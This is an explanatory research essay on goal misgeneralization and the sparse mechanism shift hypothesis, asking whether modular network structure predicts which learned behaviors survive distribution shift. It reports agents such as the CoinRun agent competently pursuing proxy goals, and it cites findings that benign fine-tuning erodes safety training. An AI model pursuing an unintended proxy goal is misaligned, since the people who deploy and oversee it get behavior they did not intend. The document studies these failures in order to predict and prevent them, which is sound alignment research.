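# Whether modular internal structure predicts which behaviors survive distribution shift

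## Distribution shift, learned goals and network modules

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it receives afterwards. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution, and all others are called out-of-distribution. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. They deliberately made sure that every wolf picture in the training data contained snow. The classifier learned to label any picture with snow "wolf" and any picture without snow "husky", regardless of the animal. A photograph of a wolf on grass is out-of-distribution, and the classifier wrongly labels it "husky".

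The classifier can still detect snow in the new photograph, but relying on snow to classify the image is now a mistake. In systems that act, the same pattern can look like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. One proposal for predicting it is to examine the network's internal structure. If a network divides into separate parts, some may keep working under a shift while others fail, and perhaps we could use the division to predict which behaviors will survive.

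### Networks and their parts

A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better. Nobody designs the resulting procedure, and it may not be divided into one routine for each job, as a hand-written program is. An imaginary network that drives a car will illustrate the terms in this section.

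A module is a part of a network that performs one function, and removing or changing it has little effect on other functions. For example, a group of units in the driving network is a module if it reads speed signs and deleting it doesn't affect steering or braking.

A circuit is the set of internal components that causally produces a given behavior. The circuit for stopping at a red light might run from units that respond to red, through units that respond to a lamp's position, to the output that applies the brake. Every behavior has a circuit in this sense, though it may be spread across much of the network. The circuit for stopping is not a module if its units are also used for steering and reading signs.

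Ablation means removing or overwriting an internal component to see what behavior changes. For example, an experimenter might set the red-detecting units to zero and check whether the car still stops.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on new data or rewards. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), its purpose is to adapt the model to a specific task or make it more useful in general. For example, InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned a large language model on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless.

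### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The standard experiments come from reinforcement learning, in which a model (the agent) acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever leads to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) adapted games from Procgen, a suite that generates new levels by program so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing moves. Their agents received only screen pixels as input and typically trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The researchers then changed one feature of the levels and observed the agents' behavior.

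In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. At test time, it appeared at random reachable places. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The maze experiment has the same design. A mouse had to find cheese in new mazes, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to that corner.

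In keys and chests, the distribution shift is a change in the ratio of keys to chests. The agent collects keys, uses one to open each chest, and receives reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting every one increased the reward. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally, it tried for the rest of an episode to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

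In goal misgeneralization, an agent acts competently in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct. "Reach the corner" and "collect keys" are proxy goals, which earn the same or nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differ from it in other environments. An agent that just gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

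Langosco and colleagues make the distinction exact by comparing two explanations of a policy's path τ. The first treats the path as an agent's pursuit of some reward function *R* and averages over the candidates to give p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | *R*) η(*R*), where η(*R*) is the prior weight of *R*. The second treats the path as the output of a device, meaning a fixed rule from observations to actions, and averages over devices in the same way to give p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment while p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. On paths constructed in a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path toward the goal's old location came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so attributing a goal to a policy in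 the video games requires judgment.

Shah and colleagues found the pattern in other settings. One agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it too and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included its mounting penalties. They also gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of algebra problems with two unknowns each. Given a problem with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer.

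*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that goals misgeneralize to some degree, but objects that no existing example comes near the degree that a catastrophe would require, and that many examples depend on very simple systems. It adds that any current language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. The objection about severity is fair, since a redundant question about the number 6 harms nobody. Shah and colleagues also note that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so its frequency in practice is unknown. The objection about explanation is weaker, because explaining a mistake is a capability, and these experiments show that a system can be capable and still pursue an unintended goal.

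### Widening the training levels

Changing where the coin appears in training can greatly reduce this failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds, but varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of randomized levels. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins placed anywhere.

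Both teams also asked whether the original agent responded to the coin at all, since an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. In the replication, the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it ignored the coin. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent that ignored it would, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin besides having a stronger habit of running right.

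Misgeneralization was harder to prevent in mazes. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built similar tasks in a simpler grid and measured what share of training levels must separate the goal from the proxy to prevent misgeneralization. In two tasks, one with cheese in the corner and one with keys and chests, agents given standard training misgeneralized until such levels made up about 10% of the total. In a third task, where the cheese normally lay on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough.

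Rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent that has learned a proxy for the goal. If rewards are scaled so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on levels that separate goal from proxy, and nothing on the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of training levels that separate the two. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best score, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the proxy policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this and propose a remedy in which an adversary keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Their strongest version resisted misgeneralization at every nonzero α they tried, down to 0.001%, but it relied on calculating the best score exactly, which current methods usually cannot do.

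### Why skill and goal look like two parts

If moving a coin spoils the pursuit of coins and leaves the jumping intact, it is tempting to conclude that one piece of machinery supplies the skill and another supplies the goal. Some systems do work that way. Shah and colleagues describe a toy assistant that books flights for a user called Alice by picking the option with the highest value of

θ₁ · cost + θ₂ · stops + θ₃ · night flight.

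The search for the highest value is the skill, and the three numbers θ are the goal. Alice's true preferences are (−1, −5, −3), meaning she dislikes expense, stopovers and night flights. The assistant learns from past choices that fit (1, −5, 2) equally well. With those numbers, it still finds the flight with the highest value, but on a new list that flight is the worst one for Alice. Anyone who opens the program can see the fault, since the numbers for cost and night flights have the wrong sign. Correcting them changes the goal without changing the skill.

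The game experiments do not show that a trained network has this layout. A single rule, "move right and jump over whatever is in the way," contains no separate goal, yet it would produce much the same behavior in CoinRun. Moving the coin would only reveal that an agent following this rule never had the coin as its goal. Shah and colleagues accordingly define a goal by behavior alone, as a task the model performs well in a given setting without further tuning.

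The same behavior can also be consistent with more than one goal. Bengio and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent as heading for the coin's original location, but when Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Their agents had two outputs on top of a shared visual network: an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. One training run had thus produced two different proxies, moving right in the actor and reaching the wall in the critic. This suggests that different parts of a network can learn different goals, although in this case the designers had built in the split between actor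 and critic.

Two goals can produce the same behavior in training but different behavior outside it, a general problem that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. More observation in the training environment cannot show which goal the agent has. Tests in new environments narrow the possibilities, and directly inspecting the network might too, as researchers have tried with maze-solving agents.

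### Two meanings of survival

A behavior can survive a distribution shift in two senses. It can persist when the weights stay frozen and the network receives new inputs, as in the tests with moved coins, moved cheese and surplus keys. It can also persist while further training on new data or rewards changes the weights.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined both with the same agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each on a second object, producing 96 more agents. For the frozen-weight test, they put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some in colors and shapes that no agent had trained on. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices, predicted the agent's preference in about 90%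 of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The agents generalized by shape more than by color, though an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things. In an earlier, similar test by Langosco and colleagues, color mattered more than shape, and an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Which feature of a goal carries over appears to depend on the features involved and the training set-up.

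Brown and Young tested whether early goals persist through training by comparing agents' preferences before and after the second stage. Agents still placed some value on features of the first object even when the second object lacked them. In a larger set of 298 agents, a model that predicted preferences from the whole training history picked the preferred object 88% of the time, compared with 77% for a version that used only the last stage. The experiments show that early goals can persist, but they used one architecture and one random seed per agent, so they do not measure how often this happens in larger systems.

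Other behaviors are fragile under further training. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), showed that fine-tuning a language model can compromise its safety training even when the data is benign.

In a single run, a behavior can carry over to a new situation and later be removed by further training. Shah and colleagues continuously trained an agent in a world where it earned reward for felling trees, and where trees grew back more slowly the fewer remained. As its skill improved, it kept felling even when trees were scarce and cleared most of its forests. After a long stretch of almost no reward, continued training taught it to leave trees standing. A structural explanation therefore has to identify both which parts of the network respond wrongly to new input when the weights are frozen and which parts further training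 changes.

A network's modular structure might predict which of its behaviors will survive a distribution shift. This hope draws on the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small distribution changes usually alter only a few of the causal mechanisms behind the data. If a network's modules match those mechanisms, only a few modules might need to change. Whether modular structure predicts what survives is a separate question for a frozen network given new inputs and for a network that is trained further.

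## The hypothesis that distribution shifts change few causal mechanisms

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis comes from research on causality. It is about the process that generates data, so applying it to a network's goals takes further steps. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) states the hypothesis in terms of structural causal models, which describe how each variable in a system gets its value.

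### Causal models and their mechanisms

A structural causal model starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Each variable Xᵢ also has an equation,

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ).

Here PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, which are its direct causes in the graph. The function fᵢ turns their values into a value for Xᵢ, and the random term Uᵢ covers every influence the model leaves out. The random terms are independent of one another.

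Schölkopf and colleagues use weather stations as an example. A station's altitude affects its average annual temperature, so the causal graph has a single arrow from altitude to temperature. Intervening on a system means replacing one or more of its equations. Moving a station up a mountain replaces the equation for altitude and lowers the temperature. Heating the station replaces the equation for temperature and leaves the altitude unchanged. Correlations alone do not show this asymmetry, because altitude and temperature each give the same amount of information about the other.

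The equations imply a particular way of splitting the joint probability distribution into factors:

P(X₁, ..., Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | PAᵢ).

This is the causal factorization. Each factor is a causal mechanism, the process that fixes one variable given its direct causes. For the weather stations, the product is P(A)P(T | A). The first factor reflects where people built the stations, and the second reflects the physics of the atmosphere. The product P(T)P(A | T) gives the same joint distribution, but its factors don't match any physical process, because a station's temperature does not determine its altitude.

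According to the independent causal mechanisms principle, changing one mechanism in a system leaves the others unchanged, and knowing one mechanism does not help describe another. Schölkopf and colleagues formalize the second condition by encoding each mechanism as a string of bits. Two mechanisms are independent if compressing their strings together saves no space compared with compressing them separately.

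Independent mechanisms can produce strongly correlated variables. High stations are colder than low ones, though decisions about where to build them have nothing to do with the physics of air. The principle also has a long history in economics. Trygve Haavelmo assumed that changing one equation of a model leaves the others unchanged, and Herbert Simon held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right kind of intervention.

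### The hypothesis and a worked example

Any difference between two distributions must come from a difference in at least one mechanism. If mechanisms do not influence one another, a change in one need not spread to the rest. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore hypothesize that small distribution changes "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" when we write the distribution as a product of its causal mechanisms, so that some of the factors usually stay the same. In a non-causal factorization, a change to one physical mechanism will alter many, if not all, of the factors.

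The invented figures below show why. They describe 100 weather stations in each of two countries, and then the first country again after its high stations have become warmer.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 1, warmer heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal factors** | | | |
| P(A): stations that are high | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| P(T given A): high stations that are cold | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| P(T given A): low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% | 20% |
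| **Non-causal factors** | | | |
| P(T): stations that are cold | 50% | 32% | 35% |
| P(A given T): cold stations that are high | 80% | 50% | 71% |
| P(A given T): warm stations that are high | 20% | 6% | 38% |

The two countries differ only in where people built the stations, so P(A) changes and P(T | A) stays the same. In the non-causal factorization, P(T) and P(A | T) both change. Country 2 has 16 cold stations among its 20 high ones and 16 among its 80 low ones, so half of its cold stations are high, compared with 80% in country 1. A forecaster who learned in country 1 to infer temperature from altitude could use the same rule in country 2, but one who learned to infer altitude from temperature would need a new rule.

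In the last column, the other mechanism changes. Warming the heights alters P(T | A) but not P(A), and both non-causal factors change again.

The hypothesis makes an empirical claim, that mechanisms rarely change, which does not follow from their independence alone. If ten mechanisms change independently, each with probability 0.1, one changes on average. If the probability is 0.9, nine change on average, and all ten change about 35% of the time. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue for the hypothesis in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* on the grounds that an agent can seldom influence many causal variables at once. This argument applies well to a shift caused by a single action, but less well to the differences that build up between two hospitals or two decades, which have many separate sources.

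### Counting changed mechanisms

If the hypothesis is true, counting changes can reveal which of two variables is the cause. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that when A causes T, a change in either P(A) or P(T | A) changes both P(T) and P(A | T). If only one mechanism has changed, the correct causal direction is therefore the one in which only one of the two distributions changed. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also proves that the direction between two variables is identifiable when only the cause varies across data sets or only the mechanism that produces the effect does.

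Both proofs assume faithfulness, which rules out exact coincidences. One such coincidence would occur if the share of cold stations in country 1 fell from 80% to 70% among the high stations and rose from 20% to 30% among the low ones. The overall share of cold stations would stay at 50%, so only one factor would change in each direction, and the number of changes would not distinguish the two directions.

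For larger systems, Perry and colleagues define the mechanism shift score of a candidate graph G as

MSS(G) = Σⱼ Σ₍ₑ,ₑ′₎ 1[Pᵉ(Xⱼ | PAⱼ) ≠ Pᵉ′(Xⱼ | PAⱼ)].

The first sum runs over the variables and the second over all pairs of environments. The bracket equals 1 if the distribution of Xⱼ, given its parents in G, differs between the two environments, and 0 otherwise. No candidate graph scores lower than the true graph.

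For the three columns of the table, the score is 4 for "altitude causes temperature" and 6 for the reverse. Comparing country 1 with either of the other columns gives one change in the causal direction and two in the reverse direction. Comparing country 2 with the warmer country 1 gives two changes in both directions, because both mechanisms differ, so this pair doesn't distinguish the directions. The example also shows why Perry and colleagues compare environments in pairs. Across all three columns, every factor varies in both directions, so a method that pools the data cannot distinguish them.

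With enough environments, the true graph almost certainly has the lowest score of all the graphs that fit a single data set equally well. If there are M such graphs, n environments, and the same probability ρ that any given mechanism differs between two environments, the probability of finding the true graph is at least

1 − M(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^⌊n/2⌋.

For two candidate graphs and 20 environments, this guarantees a probability of about 0.89 when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.22 when ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. Changes carry little information about causal direction when they are very rare or happen in nearly every environment. The method needs some mechanisms to stay fixed but works best when about half of them change, so its success is not evidence that shifts in the world are rare.

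In simulations with six variables and a perfect test for changes, the pairwise score recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments, while the pooled method recovered no more than a single data set shows. Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 cellular proteins under nine experimental conditions. Most of the inferred arrows matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were in places where other researchers suspect feedback loops or disagree about the direction. Perry and colleagues caution that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify and remains a hypothesis about causal systems, "not a fact".

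### Does the correct factorization speed up learning?

A learner whose parts match the causal mechanisms should have little to relearn after a shift that changes few of those mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues tested this conjecture on two variables, A and B, where A causes B and each has ten possible values. One model stored probability tables for P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored tables for P(B) and P(A | B). After training on plenty of data, both models fitted the training distribution equally well. The researchers then changed P(A) at random, kept P(B | A) the same, and let both models update on a stream of new examples.

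The causal model adapted faster, with the widest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples, but both models eventually reached the same accuracy. The experiment covered 100 training distributions with 100 shifts each, or 10,000 runs.

Bengio and colleagues explain the result by counting parameters. For variables with N values, P(A) has N − 1 free parameters and P(B | A) has N(N − 1). When P(A) changes, the causal model has to re-estimate only the N − 1 parameters in its table for P(A), which is 9 in this experiment. The reverse model has to re-estimate both of its tables, which have N² − 1 = 99 parameters in total. They also prove that the expected gradient (the average push that new data gives to a parameter) is zero for any table whose mechanism has not changed, provided the model learned the table correctly and the table has the right causes as inputs.

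They noted that the advantage would have been smaller if P(B | A) had changed instead. By the same count, the causal model would then have had 90 parameters to re-estimate and the reverse model 99.

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, object that counting parameters is not a rigorous explanation, because the standard guarantees for gradient descent typically do not depend on how many parameters need updating. Those guarantees depend on how far the parameters have to move. After T examples, the expected error of the averaged parameters is at most

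(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T), where δ = ‖θ⁽⁰⁾ − θ*‖².

In this formula, θ⁽⁰⁾ is the starting point, θ* is the nearest set of parameters that fits the new distribution, c sets the step size, and B limits the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models, so the comparison depends only on δ, the squared distance between θ⁽⁰⁾ and θ*. In the paper's experiments, a larger distance was associated with slower adaptation.

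When the intervention changes the cause, the causal model has the advantage of a smaller distance δ. Le Priol and colleagues prove that, for variables with K values, the reverse model's δ is at least K times as large.

Changing the effect can reverse the advantage. Le Priol and colleagues considered an intervention that draws the effect from a new distribution regardless of the cause. To picture it, imagine 20 altitude bands and a fault that makes every thermometer print random readings from one fixed distribution. The causal model has a separate temperature table for each band, and all 20 have to move to the new distribution. The reverse model has a single overall temperature table to move there. It also has to reset its altitude tables, since temperature no longer carries information about altitude, but that cost doesn't depend on what the faulty thermometers print. If the new readings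 are far enough from the old ones, the causal model has further to go. The exact difference is

δ(causal) − δ(reverse) = (K − 1)(‖s* − c‖² − R²),

where s* represents the new distribution of the effect, and the center c (not the step size above) and the radius R depend on the original distribution. The causal model is closer to its target only if s* falls within the radius.

Simulations with 20 values per variable confirmed this. When Le Priol and colleagues generated distributions as Bengio and colleagues had, the causal model adapted faster after changes to the cause, and the reverse model adapted faster after changes to the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it adapted faster overall when the two kinds of change were mixed evenly. With a second way of generating distributions, the causal model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause, and neither model had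 a consistent advantage after changes to the effect. Results were similar for normally distributed variables with ten dimensions.

*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third, sensitive variable to the analysis. If only that variable's own distribution changes, both models' parameters must move the same distance, because both models represent that distribution in the same way. Changes to the cause again favor the causal model, and changes to the effect give mixed results.

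A learner whose parts match the world's mechanisms may therefore still need to change a lot when only a few of those mechanisms change. The amount of change needed within the affected parts can matter more than the number of parts affected.

These two-variable results also concern only how models adapt through further training. In the set-up of Le Priol and colleagues, both models represent the same joint distribution before they adapt, so they are equally wrong about the shifted data at first and can differ only after further training.

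### Networks with ten or twenty variables

Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested both frozen models and further training on larger systems. They generated data from causal graphs of 10 or 20 variables and gave every model the same architecture, a stack of small neural networks with one network per variable. Each network predicts its variable from some of the others. The six learning schemes differ in which inputs the networks receive and how they train:

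| Scheme | Inputs to each small network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | Every other variable | Ordinary prediction |
| All variables, meta-learned | Every other variable | Practice at adapting quickly to many interventions |
| Causes | The variable's direct causes | Ordinary prediction |
| Effects | The variable's direct effects | Ordinary prediction |
| Causes and effects | Both | Ordinary prediction |
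| Learned causes | Causes that the model infers | Alternates between fitting the networks and choosing their inputs |

Scherrer and colleagues call the first two schemes monolithic and the others structured. In each test, they set one variable to random values, which cut its link to its causes, and measured how well the models predicted each variable from the rest.

With frozen weights and little training data, the causal models predicted better than the monolithic ones. The gap was larger for graphs with fewer arrows or more variables. With 1,000 training examples, all the schemes had similar average scores. Knowing the causal structure thus mainly reduced the amount of training data needed, especially when each variable had few causes.

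The networks that saw both causes and effects had the best average score. An effect is useful evidence about its cause unless someone has intervened on the effect, in which case relying on it is a serious mistake. When Scherrer and colleagues scored different groups of variables separately, every non-causal scheme risked catastrophic errors on the parents of the intervened variable, while the causal models stayed accurate there. The causal models did worse on variables with no causes in the graph, because they had no inputs from which to predict them.

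In this experiment, structure predicts which of a frozen model's abilities survive. A small network keeps working if its inputs are the causes of its target and the target's mechanism hasn't changed. It may fail if it infers the altered variable's causes from that variable. But predicting this requires knowing both the causal graph and which variable changed.

Scherrer and colleagues then trained the models on data from the new distribution. The structured models adapted much faster than the monolithic ones, although the causal models were only slightly faster than the other structured models. When there were few new examples, the monolithic models overfitted them, sometimes after a single update.

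When a causal model had enough data, training made large weight updates mainly to the small network whose variable had changed, even though it could alter all of the networks. The result was nearly the same as if the researchers had allowed only that network to change. In the monolithic models, training made large updates to most of their networks.

The monolithic models also consisted of separate small networks, so keeping the updates local required giving the parts the right inputs as well as dividing the model. A network that predicts altitude from temperature has to change when the thermometers break, even if it is completely separate from the other networks. The researchers had divided these models in advance, so the results don't show how much of an ordinary network changes during fine-tuning.

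On real data, choosing causal inputs has been less successful. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, examined 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the available features were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original domain and in new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to a new domain. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that the relationship between several of the "causal" features and the outcome shifted between domains, while some non-causal features stayed reliable. On this view, the tasks violated the assumptions of the causal approach and so did not test it fairly. This is a reasonable defense of the theory, but it weakens the practical case for choosing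 causal inputs. If the relationship between cause and effect often changes in real data, knowing that a feature is a cause does not guarantee that a model can rely on it in a new domain.

### What counts as small and few

The adaptation experiments cannot show that natural shifts are sparse, because Bengio et al., Le Priol et al., and Scherrer et al. all changed one variable at a time. They studied what follows if the hypothesis is true.

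Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of "few", and researchers have chosen different ones. Perry and colleagues require only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so a system in which 19 of 20 mechanisms change would still qualify. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that each mechanism changes between two settings with probability below one half. In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains*, Garg, Stettler and colleagues (2026) start from an expected probability of 10%.

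"Small" has a similar problem. A tiny change to every mechanism may barely alter the overall distribution, yet it is not sparse. Replacing just one mechanism is sparse but can alter the distribution greatly. If we call a change small because it affects few mechanisms, the hypothesis becomes true by definition.

Garg and colleagues deal with the first case by ignoring negligible changes. They restate the hypothesis as "interventions with non-negligible effects are sparse" and count a mechanism as changed only if its distribution moves by more than a threshold. They use a threshold because it is impossible to distinguish a minute change from none with finite data, and without one their method often detected interventions where there were none. The number of mechanisms counted as changed therefore depends partly on where the researcher sets the threshold.

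Whether the hypothesis holds depends even more on the choice of variables. Perry and colleagues describe a range of models for the same system, from a complete description in terms of microscopic physical laws, where no mechanism ever changes, to a very simple description that omits so many causes that every mechanism seems to change. They expect shifts to change few mechanisms in models somewhere between these extremes.

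Leaving out a single variable can make one changed mechanism look like several. Suppose that rain increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and that one city becomes rainier. Only the mechanism for rainfall has changed, but if the data don't include rainfall, the distributions of sales and jams both change, apparently by coincidence. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes changes in the underlying system from changes in the measured variables, and it treats variables that repeatedly shift together as a sign of a hidden cause.

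Mixing the variables can also destroy sparsity. Bengio and colleagues replaced A and B with two blends,

U = cos(θ)A − sin(θ)B and V = sin(θ)A + cos(θ)B.

When θ is zero, U and V are the original variables. At 45 degrees, each is an equal blend of the two originals, and a model with an arrow from U to V no longer adapts faster than one with the arrow reversed. The two cases differ only in the variables the learner uses to describe the world.

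### Finding the variables

In their main experiments, Perry et al., Bengio et al., Le Priol et al., and Scherrer et al. all supplied the correct variables in advance. Schölkopf et al. acknowledge that most research on causality does the same, and regard finding the variables as a central problem for AI. An agent that sees only pixels has to solve this problem in some form. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes one step in the program that builds a level, but many pixels on the screen.

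Sparsity may itself help find the variables. In the experiment with blended variables, Bengio and colleagues let their model adjust the angle at which it unmixed its inputs and rewarded it for adapting quickly. The model recovered the original variables, although the angle was the only number it had to learn.

Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to biology in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*. They modeled gene activity in individual cells as the result of a few hidden processes and assumed that each genetic or chemical disturbance affects only a small number of them. On two large sets of gene-disturbance experiments, models with this assumption transferred better to new disturbances than competing methods did. Garg and colleagues analyzed World Values Survey answers from different countries and inferred hidden factors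 that they interpreted as economic hardship, demographics and cultural conservatism.

Both teams built sparsity into their models, so finding sparse changes does not confirm the hypothesis. Lopez and colleagues also report better transfer, which is stronger evidence because a badly wrong sparsity assumption would probably have worsened predictions about new disturbances.

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested a representative selection of methods that infer causal variables from raw measurements. They built an optical experiment designed to satisfy the methods' core assumptions, in which the true causal variables were the inputs they controlled. All of the methods failed to recover these variables, and most also failed on a simplified synthetic version of the data. Some relied on assumptions about how the variables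 combine to produce the measurements that did not hold in the real experiment.

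## From shifts in the world to goals in a network

The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis describes the world that produces an agent's inputs. To predict goal misgeneralization from it, we also need claims about the agent's network and its training. The inference has four premises:

1. The shift changes few mechanisms in the world.
2. The network's parts match those mechanisms.
3. The goal is a part of its own.
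4. The training data reveal what that part responds to.

If all four hold, anyone who knows which mechanism will change can predict which part of the network will go wrong, and so whether the agent will lose its skill or pursue the wrong goal. CoinRun is a convenient example because the experimenters changed only the coin's position. The agents ran past the moved coin to the end of the level.

### The premises applied to CoinRun

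Let L be the layout of a level, C the coin's position, S what appears on the screen, M the agent's moves and R the reward. If we treat a whole episode as one step, the causal factorization is

P(L) · P(C | L) · P(S | L, C) · P(M | S) · P(R | L, C, M).

P(C | L) changes between training and test. In training, the coin is always beside the right-hand wall, while in the test it can be anywhere the agent can reach. The other four factors stay the same, so the first premise is true here.

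One of the unchanged factors, P(M | S), is the agent's own policy. While the weights are frozen, each screen leads to the same moves as before. Only the mix of screens changes, which changes the reward those moves earn.

Under the second premise, a network whose parts matched the mechanisms would represent where coins usually lie in one part and what earns reward in another. Touching the coin earns 10 points both before and after the shift, so the part for reward would still be correct. The coin is also visible on the screen, so the agent could go straight to it.

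The goal "reach the right end" mixes the two mechanisms together. For an agent that doesn't look at the coin, the expected reward for going to a place x is

10 · P(C = x | L),

which in training is 10 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. An agent that learns to value places in this way has built the coin's usual position into its goal. Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun is therefore evidence against a perfect match between parts and mechanisms, though the network might still have parts of some other kind.

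The third premise fits some designs better than others. Langosco and colleagues suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. Some agents have a separate model for each and use both to plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving such an agent's model of the world can make goal misgeneralization worse if its reward model is biased, because the agent then plans more competently toward the wrong goal. The CoinRun agents were not built to plan this way, so any separate goal inside them would have to come from training.

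Even in planning agents, the separation between goals and capabilities can be incomplete. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets, evaluate them and then try to reach one. In these agents, goal misgeneralization corresponds to choosing an invalid target, and capability failure corresponds to being unable to reach the chosen target. But to evaluate a target, the agent must use knowledge of its own skills to judge whether and how it could get there. A single fault in the evaluation can therefore damage both the choice of goal and the pursuit of it.

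### A selector and a navigator

Suppose that the third premise is true of a CoinRun agent. We can then write its policy as

M = N(S, g(S)).

The selector g takes in the screen and outputs a target position. The navigator N takes in the screen and the target, and outputs moves that bring the agent there. The agent's success rate is

P(coin) = Σ P(L) Σ P(C | L) · h(L, C),

where the sums run over layouts and coin positions, and h(L, C) is the probability that the agent touches a coin at C in layout L. Moving the coin changes only P(C | L), which supplies the weights in this average. The agent keeps its success rate if h is high in the places that gain weight.

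In an invented example, each level has ten obstacles, and the navigator clears each with probability 0.99. In training, the coin lies beyond the tenth obstacle, so the agent reaches it with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In the test, the coin is equally likely to lie just after any of the ten. One third of the test coins happen to lie on the path of an agent running to the right end.

With a "coin" selector, the agent's test score is the average of 0.99¹, 0.99² and so on up to 0.99¹⁰, which is 95%. This is slightly higher than in training because the coins are closer on average. With a "right end" selector, the agent gets as far as the coin equally often but touches it only a third of those times, so it scores 32%.

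An undivided policy has no separate selector, and its score depends on how it uses the coin. The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" ignores the coin and gives the same results as the "right end" selector. Another undivided policy might time every jump by the distance to the coin, so moving the coin would make it mistime jumps. If it clears each obstacle with probability 0.90 in the test, it gets as far as the coin 59% of the time and touches it 20% of the time.

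| Policy | Gets the coin in training | Gets the coin in the test | Clears each obstacle in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Coin" selector and navigator | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| "Right end" selector and navigator | 90% | 32% | 99% |
| Undivided, ignores the coin | 90% | 32% | 99% |
| Undivided, times jumps by the coin | 90% | 20% | 90% |

The "right end" selector and the undivided policy that ignores the coin have identical scores, although only one of them contains a goal.

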